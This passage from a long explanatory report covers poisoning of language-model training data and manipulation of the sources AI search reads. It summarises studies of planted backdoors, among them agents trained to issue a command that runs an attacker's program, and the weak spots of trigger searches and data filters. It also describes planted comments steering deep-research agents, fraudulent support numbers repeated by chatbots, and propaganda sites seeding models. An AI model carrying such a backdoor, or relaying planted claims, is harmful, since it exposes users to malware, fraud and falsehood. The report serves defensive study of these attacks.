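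The team then tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, almost regardless of the rate. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the post-training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to make it comply with harmful requests containing the trigger.

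The 250-document result has limits. Training a model to produce gibberish could make the news-answer service useless on some subject, but it couldn't make the service give false answers about it. The 72 models also went through pretraining only. When the researchers continued training the German-switching models on clean text, that backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, whereas the model with 520 billion weights mentioned earlier may need 11 trillion, about 42 times as many. The claim that 250 documents would be enough at that scale is an extrapolation.

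*Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of post-training, suggests that the amount of clean data can affect whether a backdoor survives. Doubling the clean data removed a backdoor completely when every training step used the whole dataset, but only partly when each step used a small random batch, which is the usual practice. A likely reason is that some batches happen to contain more poison than others, and training on those batches pushes the model harder towards the planted behaviour.

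The fixed number also doesn't apply to attackers who simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with and without corrupted tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants rose with model size when the researchers compared models at equivalent stages of training. An attacker who doubles the share of poison multiplies the damage by 2^a, and keeping that share constant in a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as much poison. General damage has to compete with all the clean text, while a rare trigger has almost no competition.

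### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

The 2025 study did not settle whether a more harmful behaviour planted in pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Each model then went through three kinds of clean post-training: imitating good answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising tasks for reward. This produced agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine.

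The researchers compared two designs of poison. In one, the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and gave the malicious command. In the other, ordinary-looking prose stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. They also compared two types of trigger. An attacker would have to plant the rare string somewhere the agent will read it, while the ordinary text turns up by itself in some users' requests. These are the results for the prose design after all the post-training:

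| Weights | Ordinary text, per try | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a request as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If a user makes the request once, the attack succeeds about half the time. For the rare string, the success rate per try was 1.8%. If the tries were independent, about 44% of requests would have had at least one success. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered in a small share of the requests.

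The figures also varied a lot between training runs. At 1.7 billion weights, the three runs with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-try measure.

The prose design worked far better than the imitated conversations, which reached 3.2% with ordinary text and 0.0% with the rare string at the largest size. The researchers suggest that an imitated conversation teaches a way of replying, which later conversations overwrite, while a stated fact remains available for the model to act on. Prose is also harder for filters to pick out of a corpus than a block of scripted dialogue.

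At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens in about 500,000 documents, far more than in the 2025 study. The team also tried 2,500 documents in a single run, using the rare string and a model with 4 billion weights. The command then appeared at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the full amount of poison. The backdoor barely survived, so the 92.7% result gives little indication of what an attacker could do with a few hundred documents.

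### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models picked the right first word of a command on 67.2% of ordinary tasks, and the clean model did so on 64.6%. The malicious command never appeared in the answers to those tasks, and it appeared in at most 0.06% of samples when the attack requests lacked the trigger.

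A good backdoor gives this result because ordinary tests compare g(x) with f(x) on inputs where the two agree. If a share s of the test prompts contains the trigger, and the trigger works with probability p, a test of n prompts should produce about n × s × p suspicious answers. If the trigger is a string that no ordinary person types, s is zero, and the expected number of suspicious answers stays zero however many prompts are run.

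The same reasoning explains why clean post-training left the backdoor in place. Post-training adjusts the weights to improve answers to its own examples, and none of those examples contained the trigger. In this experiment, the first stage of post-training even made the backdoor more effective. With the ordinary-text trigger and a model of 4 billion weights, the rate of success within 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after that stage. Before that stage, the model had not learned the conversation format used for the test requests.

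A defender can also search a finished model for its trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a suspicious input found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger.

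A cruder method tried about 24,000 strings and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger in the list, so the result shows only that a trigger stands out once it is tried. Trying every pair of those strings would mean testing 576 million candidates, so the method cannot feasibly search for triggers of several words.

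They also noticed that some backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which could make an auditor suspicious even without the trigger. All of these backdoors came from post-training data that was 1% to 10% poisoned, so a smaller share of poison in pretraining data may leave fainter signs.

### From a web page into a corpus

A poisoned page has no effect until a developer's crawler has collected it and the developer's filters have let it through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, introduced a method called HALFLIFE in July 2026 to estimate how often that happens. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts automated comments on other people's pages. The chance that one attempt ends up in the training data is

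P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers start from, and found comment systems on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with planted ones, so that they never posted anything on a live site. The program that pulls plain text out of a web page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus, then passed 5.5% of the pages. The product is

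0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

An attacker would need roughly 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000, attempts to get 250 pages into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment box, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 that take comments. Automated posting could handle even 190,000 attempts, and campaigns of this sort already exist. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes a coordinated attempt by the pro-Russian Pravda network to get AI models to repeat propaganda.

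The figure of 190,000 is probably too low for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, most of them gibberish. Planted comments in the HALFLIFE study averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, on pages full of other text, so 250 such pages may not have the same effect as 250 of the longer documents. Graf and colleagues also found that when a language model rewrites web pages before training, as some developers now do, the gibberish kind of poison disappears, but about two-thirds of planted claims about the world survive. They could not see spam protection that runs on a site's own server, so fewer than 3.4% of pages may be open to an attacker. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently.

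The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons other than the planted text. They passed 7.2% of pages that kept their original comments and 5.5% of pages containing poison.

There is now also direct evidence that planted text gets through filtering. Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers deliberate errors or endless pages of nonsense. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026. They then searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, which draws on earlier crawls, and found one page of machine-made nonsense from early 2025. The crawls they searched had collected 36 pages from the same source, and FineWeb's filters pass about 3% of its pages, so about one page would be expected to get through. A single page of nonsense is harmless, but a more careful attacker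 would use the same route.

### Does a larger model keep more of the poison or less?

Graf and colleagues also tested how planted comments affect a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They measured how often each model gave the higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model favoured that company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest did so 19.0 points more often.

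Clean post-training removed much of this bias, and generally removed more from larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 points, about 40% of the original shift, and the largest kept 2.6 points, about 14%. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, however, the backdoor was stronger after post-training in larger models, rising from 13.1% to 92.7%.

The different measures don't explain this, because the backdoor's per-try success rate, which is closer to an average like the one Graf and colleagues used, also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 50.9%. The difference in scale might explain it, since the company experiment stopped at 1.3 billion weights and the backdoor experiment started at 0.6 billion. Only two models in the company experiment fall in the range that both studies cover, and the bias left after post-training was slightly higher in the larger one, at 2.6 points for 1.3 billion weights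 compared with 0.9 for 709 million. The decline with size therefore comes from comparisons with models smaller than any in the backdoor experiment, and the two results may not conflict at larger sizes.

The trigger is another possible explanation. A preference between two well-known companies affects answers to ordinary questions, and the rest of the corpus and the post-training examples contain plenty of text that bears on how to answer them. A larger model may learn more from that text. The backdoor depends on a rare association that neither the clean corpus nor the post-training examples contradict, so a larger model's better memory for rare associations helps the attacker.

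The variety of the poison could matter too. Graf and colleagues drew the planted passages for each pair of companies from 40 short texts. Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs across thousands of topics and dozens of styles, which makes a model more likely to learn the general rule than particular sentences. In Hu and colleagues' study, prose also worked better than imitated conversations. But in Graf and colleagues' study, texts without conversational labels left almost no bias in the larger models after post-training, so format alone is an unlikely explanation. A direct test would plant the same company preference in the same models, varying only whether the poison includes a trigger.

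If the trigger explanation is right, crude slanted claims become less of a concern as models grow, while hidden behaviours become more of one. An operator who read only one of the two studies could then generalise wrongly from it.

### False facts without triggers

The company experiment shows that planted preferences can be weak, but plain false facts can have a stronger effect when the training text repeats them often enough. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining existing models on plausible misinformation. When at least half of the relevant training items were false, more than 55% of the answers changed from the correct fact to the false one, with no broad loss of performance.

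People use models for more than answering direct questions, so in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model that gives a false answer also makes false decisions. They trained eight models, with half a billion to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 statements per fact, each naming the wrong capital for a country. They also trained a control version of each model on the same text with the true capitals.

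They then used the models in a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the planted one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cities. Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so the program can identify the right city even if one answer is wrong. The program never changes, so its pick can change only if the model's answers do.

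When asked directly, the falsely trained models preferred the planted capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the planted capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the truthfully trained controls. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Planted capital preferred in direct questions | Planted capital picked in game: true training, then false | Correct pick in game: true training, then false |
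|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9%, 21.3% | 56.5%, 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1%, 2.8% | 95.8%, 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1%, 13.4% | 88.1%, 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 96.1% |

The last column also shows damage beyond the planted falsehood. Gemma-2-9B picked the correct capital 26.4 points less often, but picked the planted one only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the loss went to cities that nobody had planted, so an operator looking only for the planted falsehood would miss most of the damage. This can happen because a mixture of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can match the pattern of a third city.

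False training can also change a model's decisions even when the model prefers the true answer to a direct question. With 500 false statements per fact, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training had changed a correct pick to the planted one. Direct questions therefore overstate the effect on some decisions and miss it in others.

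Correcting the model afterwards did not reliably help. In one set of runs, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the truth again. It preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, so it would have passed an audit. But in the game it was right on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than picking a city at random (12.5%). A model given the same correction without the earlier false training was right on 88.4%. When they had added the false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing the true ones, correction restored most of the ability. They tested one model with three runs per condition, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

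They also studied a real rumour from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using prompts that mostly did not mention arson.

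The models trained on the misleading posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Of the 15 false answers, 7 gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13. Someone checking the news-answer service only for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To find out whether the number or the wording in the posts caused the errors, the researchers wrote passages that varied each separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly led to no claims of arrests, though 41.7% of answers repeated the wrong number. The false claims of arrests came from the wording, so a fact-checker who corrected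 only the number would not have stopped them.

As training continued after the models had first seen the posts, the misled models gave the number 183 less often. Asked how many people had been charged over deliberately lit fires, they gave it in 22 of 48 replies early on and in 3 at the end. But comparing their answers with fixed thresholds of 50 and 100 led to the wrong conclusion in 78 of 96 cases early on and in 86 at the end. Models trained on neutral text were wrong in 68 of 96 cases at the end, so the posts caused only part of the error.

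The doses in these experiments were high. The 100 bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens, far more than any rumour's share of a web-scale corpus. The experiments most closely resemble a case where a developer updates a model on a narrow collection of recent news, which may repeat a rumour many times.

### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

Developers would like to filter poison out before training. Suppose the largest corpus in the 2025 study consists of 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 of them are poisoned. A detector has recall r, the share of poisoned documents it catches, and false-alarm rate q, the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. If π is the share of documents that are poisoned, the share of flagged documents that really are poisoned is

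rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π)).

With a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector catches 248 of the 250 poisoned documents but also flags about 260,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 1,050 is poisoned.

A developer can still use the detector by deleting every flagged document, without checking each one or accusing anybody. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far below the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. An attacker who knows about the detector can plant 25,000 documents so that 250 survive. Good recall therefore multiplies the number of documents the attacker must plant by 100, but it doesn't prevent the attack. A filter that caught only 40% would raise the requirement from 250 documents to about 417, a small obstacle.

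Real filters are worse than this imaginary one. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a mean recall of 98.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.4% on collections of paired images and text, across 19 kinds of poisoning. At those rates, filtering 260 million documents would delete 14 million clean ones to catch 246 poisoned ones. The best older filter in the same comparison caught 46.9% of the poison and flagged 23.0% of the clean data.

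Poisoned examples that read like normal text are hard to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) screened contributions to a post-training dataset with three programs that look for unusual text and with an LLM judge. Most of the set-ups caught no poisoned examples, because the examples were relevant to the subject, well written and looked harmless.

Published figures may also overstate how well the filters work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of filters that screen pages for AI search, a related task. Twelve did not report a false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Eight used poison that repeated the target question word for word, which gives a filter an easy clue that a real attacker could leave out.

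Standard quality filters are not enough to keep out poisoned data, because they measure the form of a text and not its truth. Zhang and colleagues collected computer code from a service that generates faulty code for crawlers, and 66.5% of the samples they checked by hand contained errors. The filters of a public pipeline passed 93.6% of the collected code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose passed, depending on the pipeline. The researchers also made their own nonsense pages, and a small change in formatting alone raised the share that passed one pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

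### Where the data came from

If the text gives no sign of poisoning, a developer can check where it came from and who could have changed it. Graf and colleagues propose extracting user comments separately from the main text, so that developers can drop them or hold them to a stricter standard. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to catch a sudden batch of new comments. Zhang and colleagues add that people who run poisoning services often announce them publicly. All three sources whose output they found in Common Crawl had appeared in community posts, so a developer could have blocked them without reading their pages.

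Each of these measures targets a term in the HALFLIFE formula. If a developer removes every comment before training, the second term falls to zero for this route. This is a stronger defence than a detector because an attacker can't get around it by rewording the comment. But it doesn't stop an attacker who owns a website, and it also discards honest comments, which in some subjects contain the most useful text on the page.

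Provenance also matters after pretraining. A developer who downloads a shared dataset or a partly trained model inherits whatever its makers put in. Post-training in the experiment by Hu and colleagues was clean only because the researchers controlled every stage. A record of which files went into which model would at least let a developer trace bad behaviour to particular files and retrain without them. Groups building models for languages with little text on the web have the least room to be selective, and Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can fill a larger part of such a corpus with the same effort.

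### A sincere person who repeats a falsehood

Suppose a retired engineer wrongly believes that his town's tap water causes a certain illness. Over several years he makes the claim a thousand times, under his own name and in different words, in comments, forum posts and letters. Hardly anyone else writes about the town's water, so his posts are most of what a crawler finds on the subject. A model trained on them may repeat his claim when a reader asks the news-answer service whether the water is safe.

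The engineer wants his neighbours to believe him and may never have thought about language models. His posts are an ordinary error rather than an adversarial risk, because he isn't trying to attack the model. If a company that sells water filters had paid someone to write the same thousand posts, the training text and the resulting model would be the same, and no detector that reads only the text could separate the two cases. Provenance checks might even make the engineer's posts look more trustworthy, since he has a real name, a long history and no sudden burst of activity.

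A developer could limit the damage by counting sources instead of statements, so that a thousand posts by one person weigh little more than one. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether the engineer is sincere, and the method would also limit the company's influence unless it spread its posts over many accounts. Removing duplicates, which developers already do, is a weak version of the same idea, because it removes copied text but not a claim that is reworded each time. Counting sources would also reduce the influence of people who write often and accurately about neglected subjects.

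Deleting the engineer's posts because they are false would be more direct, but the developer would have to know whether they and millions of other claims are false. If the engineer had been right about the water, his thousand posts would have been the best source on the subject, and with them filtered out, the service would have told readers that the water was safe.

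## Planting claims in the sources that AI search reads

The engineer with the tap-water theory can also reach readers before any developer trains a model on his posts. When somebody asks the news-answer service about the water, its search component may find one of his comments, and the language model may repeat the claim. Planting a claim to get that result is source manipulation. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it can work as soon as a search engine lists the page, and the operator can stop it by excluding the page.

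A planted claim means the same thing to a human visitor as to the model, unlike the instruction in a prompt injection. Both can be written in the imperative, but a comment urging diners to choose a certain restaurant is advice to diners, and a model that passes it on has treated it as advice. A filter that looks for hidden commands isn't designed to stop such a comment.

### What an outsider can reach

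An outsider can't edit the questions people ask an AI search service but can sometimes influence what they ask. Anyone who spreads a rumour under an unusual name can expect curious people to search for that name, and at first the only pages that use it will be those spreading the rumour.

The language model then turns the question into search queries. A deep-research agent, which writes a long report with sources, may send dozens, worded differently on every run. The outsider never sees these queries but can guess their subject, since nearly all will mention water filters.

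Outsiders have the most opportunity to plant claims at the step where a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for a query. They can publish a new page and get it ranked, but this is hard enough to support a large industry of consultants. Adding a comment to a discussion that already ranks well is much easier.

Next, the system selects how much of each page to pass to the model. Some systems pass on only the snippet, the line or two of text shown with each search result. Others fetch the page and either cut it to a fixed length or keep the passages that most resemble the question. At this step, the outsider controls the wording of the claim but not what surrounds it.

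Finally, the model writes the answer. It can state the claim as fact, attribute it to its source, contradict it or leave it out. The outsider can affect this only through how convincing the claim looks and how many other retrieved pages support it.

Marketers call their work on these steps generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO), after search engine optimisation. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, trace the term GEO to Aggarwal and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an authoritative tone, quotations, citations and statistics, none of which is dishonest in itself, affect whether a page appears in a generated answer.

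### The same few pages

In a May 2026 study, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how widely a single comment can spread. They put 176 questions to three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software, brunch and cancelling a subscription, with many rewordings of each. The researchers chose subjects on which people want other people's advice and manipulation would be profitable, so the results do not describe web searches in general.

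Pages written by users, on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the links the agents retrieved, depending on the agent. More than half of those were on Reddit. The same pages also kept coming back. For a page u and a topic with n questions, the researchers define

recurrence(u) = (number of the n questions for which the agent retrieved u) / n.

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing two products. Sending many queries therefore doesn't ensure that an agent gathers independent evidence. An attacker who finds one such page can affect the answers to many related questions without knowing how anyone will phrase them.

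To test this without misleading the public, the researchers placed a program between the agents and the search engine. When a search returned the chosen page, the program added a sentence of about 13 words to the page's snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. The sentence recommended a product or business that did not exist. If the search didn't return the page, the program changed nothing.

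| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | Reports naming the invented product, among those runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

### What "once returned" leaves out

The middle column is the source of the study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%. The abstract gives it as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the results it is the share that name the invented product once the search has returned the altered snippet. If E is the event that the snippet comes back and M the event that the report names the product, then

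Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E).

Pr(M), the chance that a person who asks the question gets the false recommendation, was 22% to 37%. For Co-STORM, it was 0.606 × 0.506, or about 30.7%. The conditional rate, Pr(M | E), measures how readily the agent accepts what it finds.

Even those overall rates assume a well-placed attacker. The researchers chose each target from pages that the same agent had retrieved for the same questions in earlier, unaltered runs, whereas an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. They also assumed that no moderator would delete the planted sentence before the agent saw it, and that the sentence would appear in the snippet, although the search engine chooses the snippet's text.

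A second test relaxed the assumption about snippets by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. With three threads altered per topic, 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product. Burying the text in a long page therefore protected the agents less than one might expect, probably because none of them weighed one part of a page against another.

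Results also varied by subject. When the search returned the snippet, reports recommended an invented roadside-assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency 0% to 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model is more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Searches for questions about weight-loss or muscle supplements almost never returned the altered page. But when the team ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from online groups about supplements with little evidence behind them, the search returned planted text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

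The researchers did not attack any commercial system, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web. For those systems, they could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in reports from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's system may therefore be much less exposed, though a list of citations doesn't show everything that an agent read. In a much smaller test on a live product, described by Marketplace in October 2026, a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. This shows that the attack can work on a commercial chatbot, but a single example can't show how often it would.

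### What it costs to ignore user-written pages

The simplest defence is to drop user-written pages before the model reads them. Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM by blocking eight sites. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and its reports became shorter and cited fewer sources.

The researchers conclude that this defence lowers quality, but they measured very little loss. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and gave them 4.30 out of 5 without the defence and 4.26 with it. The researchers reply that such grades mostly reflect how well the model that produced the reports writes. Someone with a subscription that is hard to cancel benefits from the account of a person who has managed it, and a grader that rewards smooth coverage may not give a lower score when that account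 is missing. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it, for example by checking whether the advice worked. Blocking also fails against an attacker who owns a website or breaks into someone else's.

Subtler filters did worse. One common filter discards text that a language model finds improbable, because attacks are expected to look strange. But the planted sentences were slightly more predictable than real users' writing, so this filter would have removed honest comments first. Comparing a manipulated report with a clean one on the same question didn't help either, because the two differed less than clean reports on different questions within a topic. The team estimated that having a language model check each user-written snippet would increase the number of model calls by only 7% to 11%, but it did not test how many planted sentences this would catch.

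### Telephone numbers that lead to fraudsters

The most damaging cases outside the laboratory involve customer support. In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* described a campaign in which fraudsters publish false telephone numbers for airlines, banks and travel sites so that chatbots will give them to customers. ilSoftware.it attributes the research to Vigilance Security, which calls the campaign Dark Sourcery. The fraudsters post on forums and review sites, and on university and government websites, which search engines tend to trust. A customer who asks for an airline's number may get the number of a call centre run by the fraudsters.

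Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers phoned some of the numbers and reached people posing as support staff, so the existence of the fraudulent numbers is well established. The security firm's own count of 374 affected brands covers the names the fraudsters used. It doesn't measure how many chatbots gave out a false number or how often they did so. Nobody knows how many people have lost money.

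Separate findings show that the basic method works at least sometimes. In a December 2025 statement carried by Business Wire, another security company, Aurascape, described false airline phone numbers planted in much the same way. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* records an AI-written search summary that gave users of a payment service a false support number. *AI Search Poisoning*, a post on the fraud specialist's blog Frank on Fraud, describes a customer who called a planted number, gave his card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning. Aurascape also found answers that gave the right number but drew on the fraudsters' pages, so a test that checks only the number would miss this early warning sign.

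The companies' replies show that the problem fits poorly into the usual ways of reporting security flaws. Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that misleading AI answers were outside its reward programme for reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary. Such variation is a reason to ask the same question many times and report how often the attack succeeds. By OpenAI's standard, the Cornell attack, which succeeded in about a third of runs, would not be reproducible either. In a separate statement, quoted in ITZine's *Google вывел мошеннические номера в результатах поиска*, Google said that its spam protections are effective at keeping scams out of its AI summaries.

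### Hoaxers and sellers on Reddit

Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). This makes it attractive to people with very different motives for planting claims. Members of r/PoisonAI, which some reports call r/poison, post absurd news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The founder told Exame in *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) that he started the group because he hates generative AI.

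In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies. The summary relied on Reddit posts, a fake local news site and unrelated pages, according to Exame. This was not a hallucination, because the model had not invented the story. The evidence is good because the planted posts are public and journalists could compare them with the answer. The answer has since been corrected, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

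A second hoax worked less well. Members invented a doctor whose name was a pun on "poison AI". The planted material reached Google's AI summary, but the summary correctly described the doctor as a fictional character from an internet joke. It also gave details of the joke's supposed background and cited a site for booking medical appointments.

Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts satire. The site's rules are about misleading people, and human readers would recognise the posts as jokes. For the operator of an AI search service, however, repeating a joke as news is as much a failure as repeating a lie.

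Sellers are harder to spot because they want their posts to look ordinary. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a group about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy, saying that companies were using the group to influence chatbots. In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs quoted moderators who described accounts with believable histories and real people paid to take part. They also worried about punishing honest members.

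This case shows that experienced moderators saw enough suspicious posting to close a popular subject. It doesn't show how many of the posts came from companies, or whether any chatbot repeated them. The 10% rate in the Cornell supplement test is an estimate of what could happen, based on simulated planted text. Reddit told AdNews that its own AI tools now block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Without an estimate of how many fakes remain, we can learn little from those figures about what AI search still reads.

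### One answer in three, or one in twenty

The longest debate about source manipulation concerns the pro-Russian Pravda network. In February 2025, researchers at the American Sunlight Project mapped 182 of its web domains, which published about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone seemed to read them, and the sites were so awkward to use that the researchers suspected they were meant for software. They used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false stories in bulk so that language models will repeat them.

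The following month, the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in about one of every three responses. Sadeghi co-wrote the audit and now works for a company that sells monitoring of such campaigns. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*.

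A study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different figure. On 22 April 2025, its researchers ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers that linked to Pravda warned about the claim or the source, but four used the link to support the falsehood.

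The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Their own set contained five prompts adapted from NewsGuard, three about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the links can be broken down by type:

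- NewsGuard's prompts: 14 of 160 answers (9%)
- well-known, debunked claims: 0 of 96
- details found only in Pravda stories: 20 of 160 (13%)

The mixture of prompts can't account for the whole gap with NewsGuard. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate on those would have been 13%, well below 33%. The rest must come from other differences, such as which chatbots the two groups tested, which of NewsGuard's prompts the second group used, and how each group counted a repeated claim.

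The breakdown supports the researchers' explanation that the Pravda links come from data voids. If the network had influenced models more generally, its links should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims, and none did.

This is good evidence against the idea that millions of articles can outweigh reputable coverage. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, which the study's title presents as the alternative, because somebody had to write the pages that filled those voids. An organisation that publishes millions of articles on every obscure subject it can find will end up as the only source on some of them, which would produce the same pattern of links. The researchers also acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose. The two explanations are better read as parts of one process, in which a void leaves an answer vulnerable to planted pages.

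### Audits of newer models

Both tests date from spring 2025 and used models that are now old. The later audits have not settled the dispute, mainly because each used a different kind of question.

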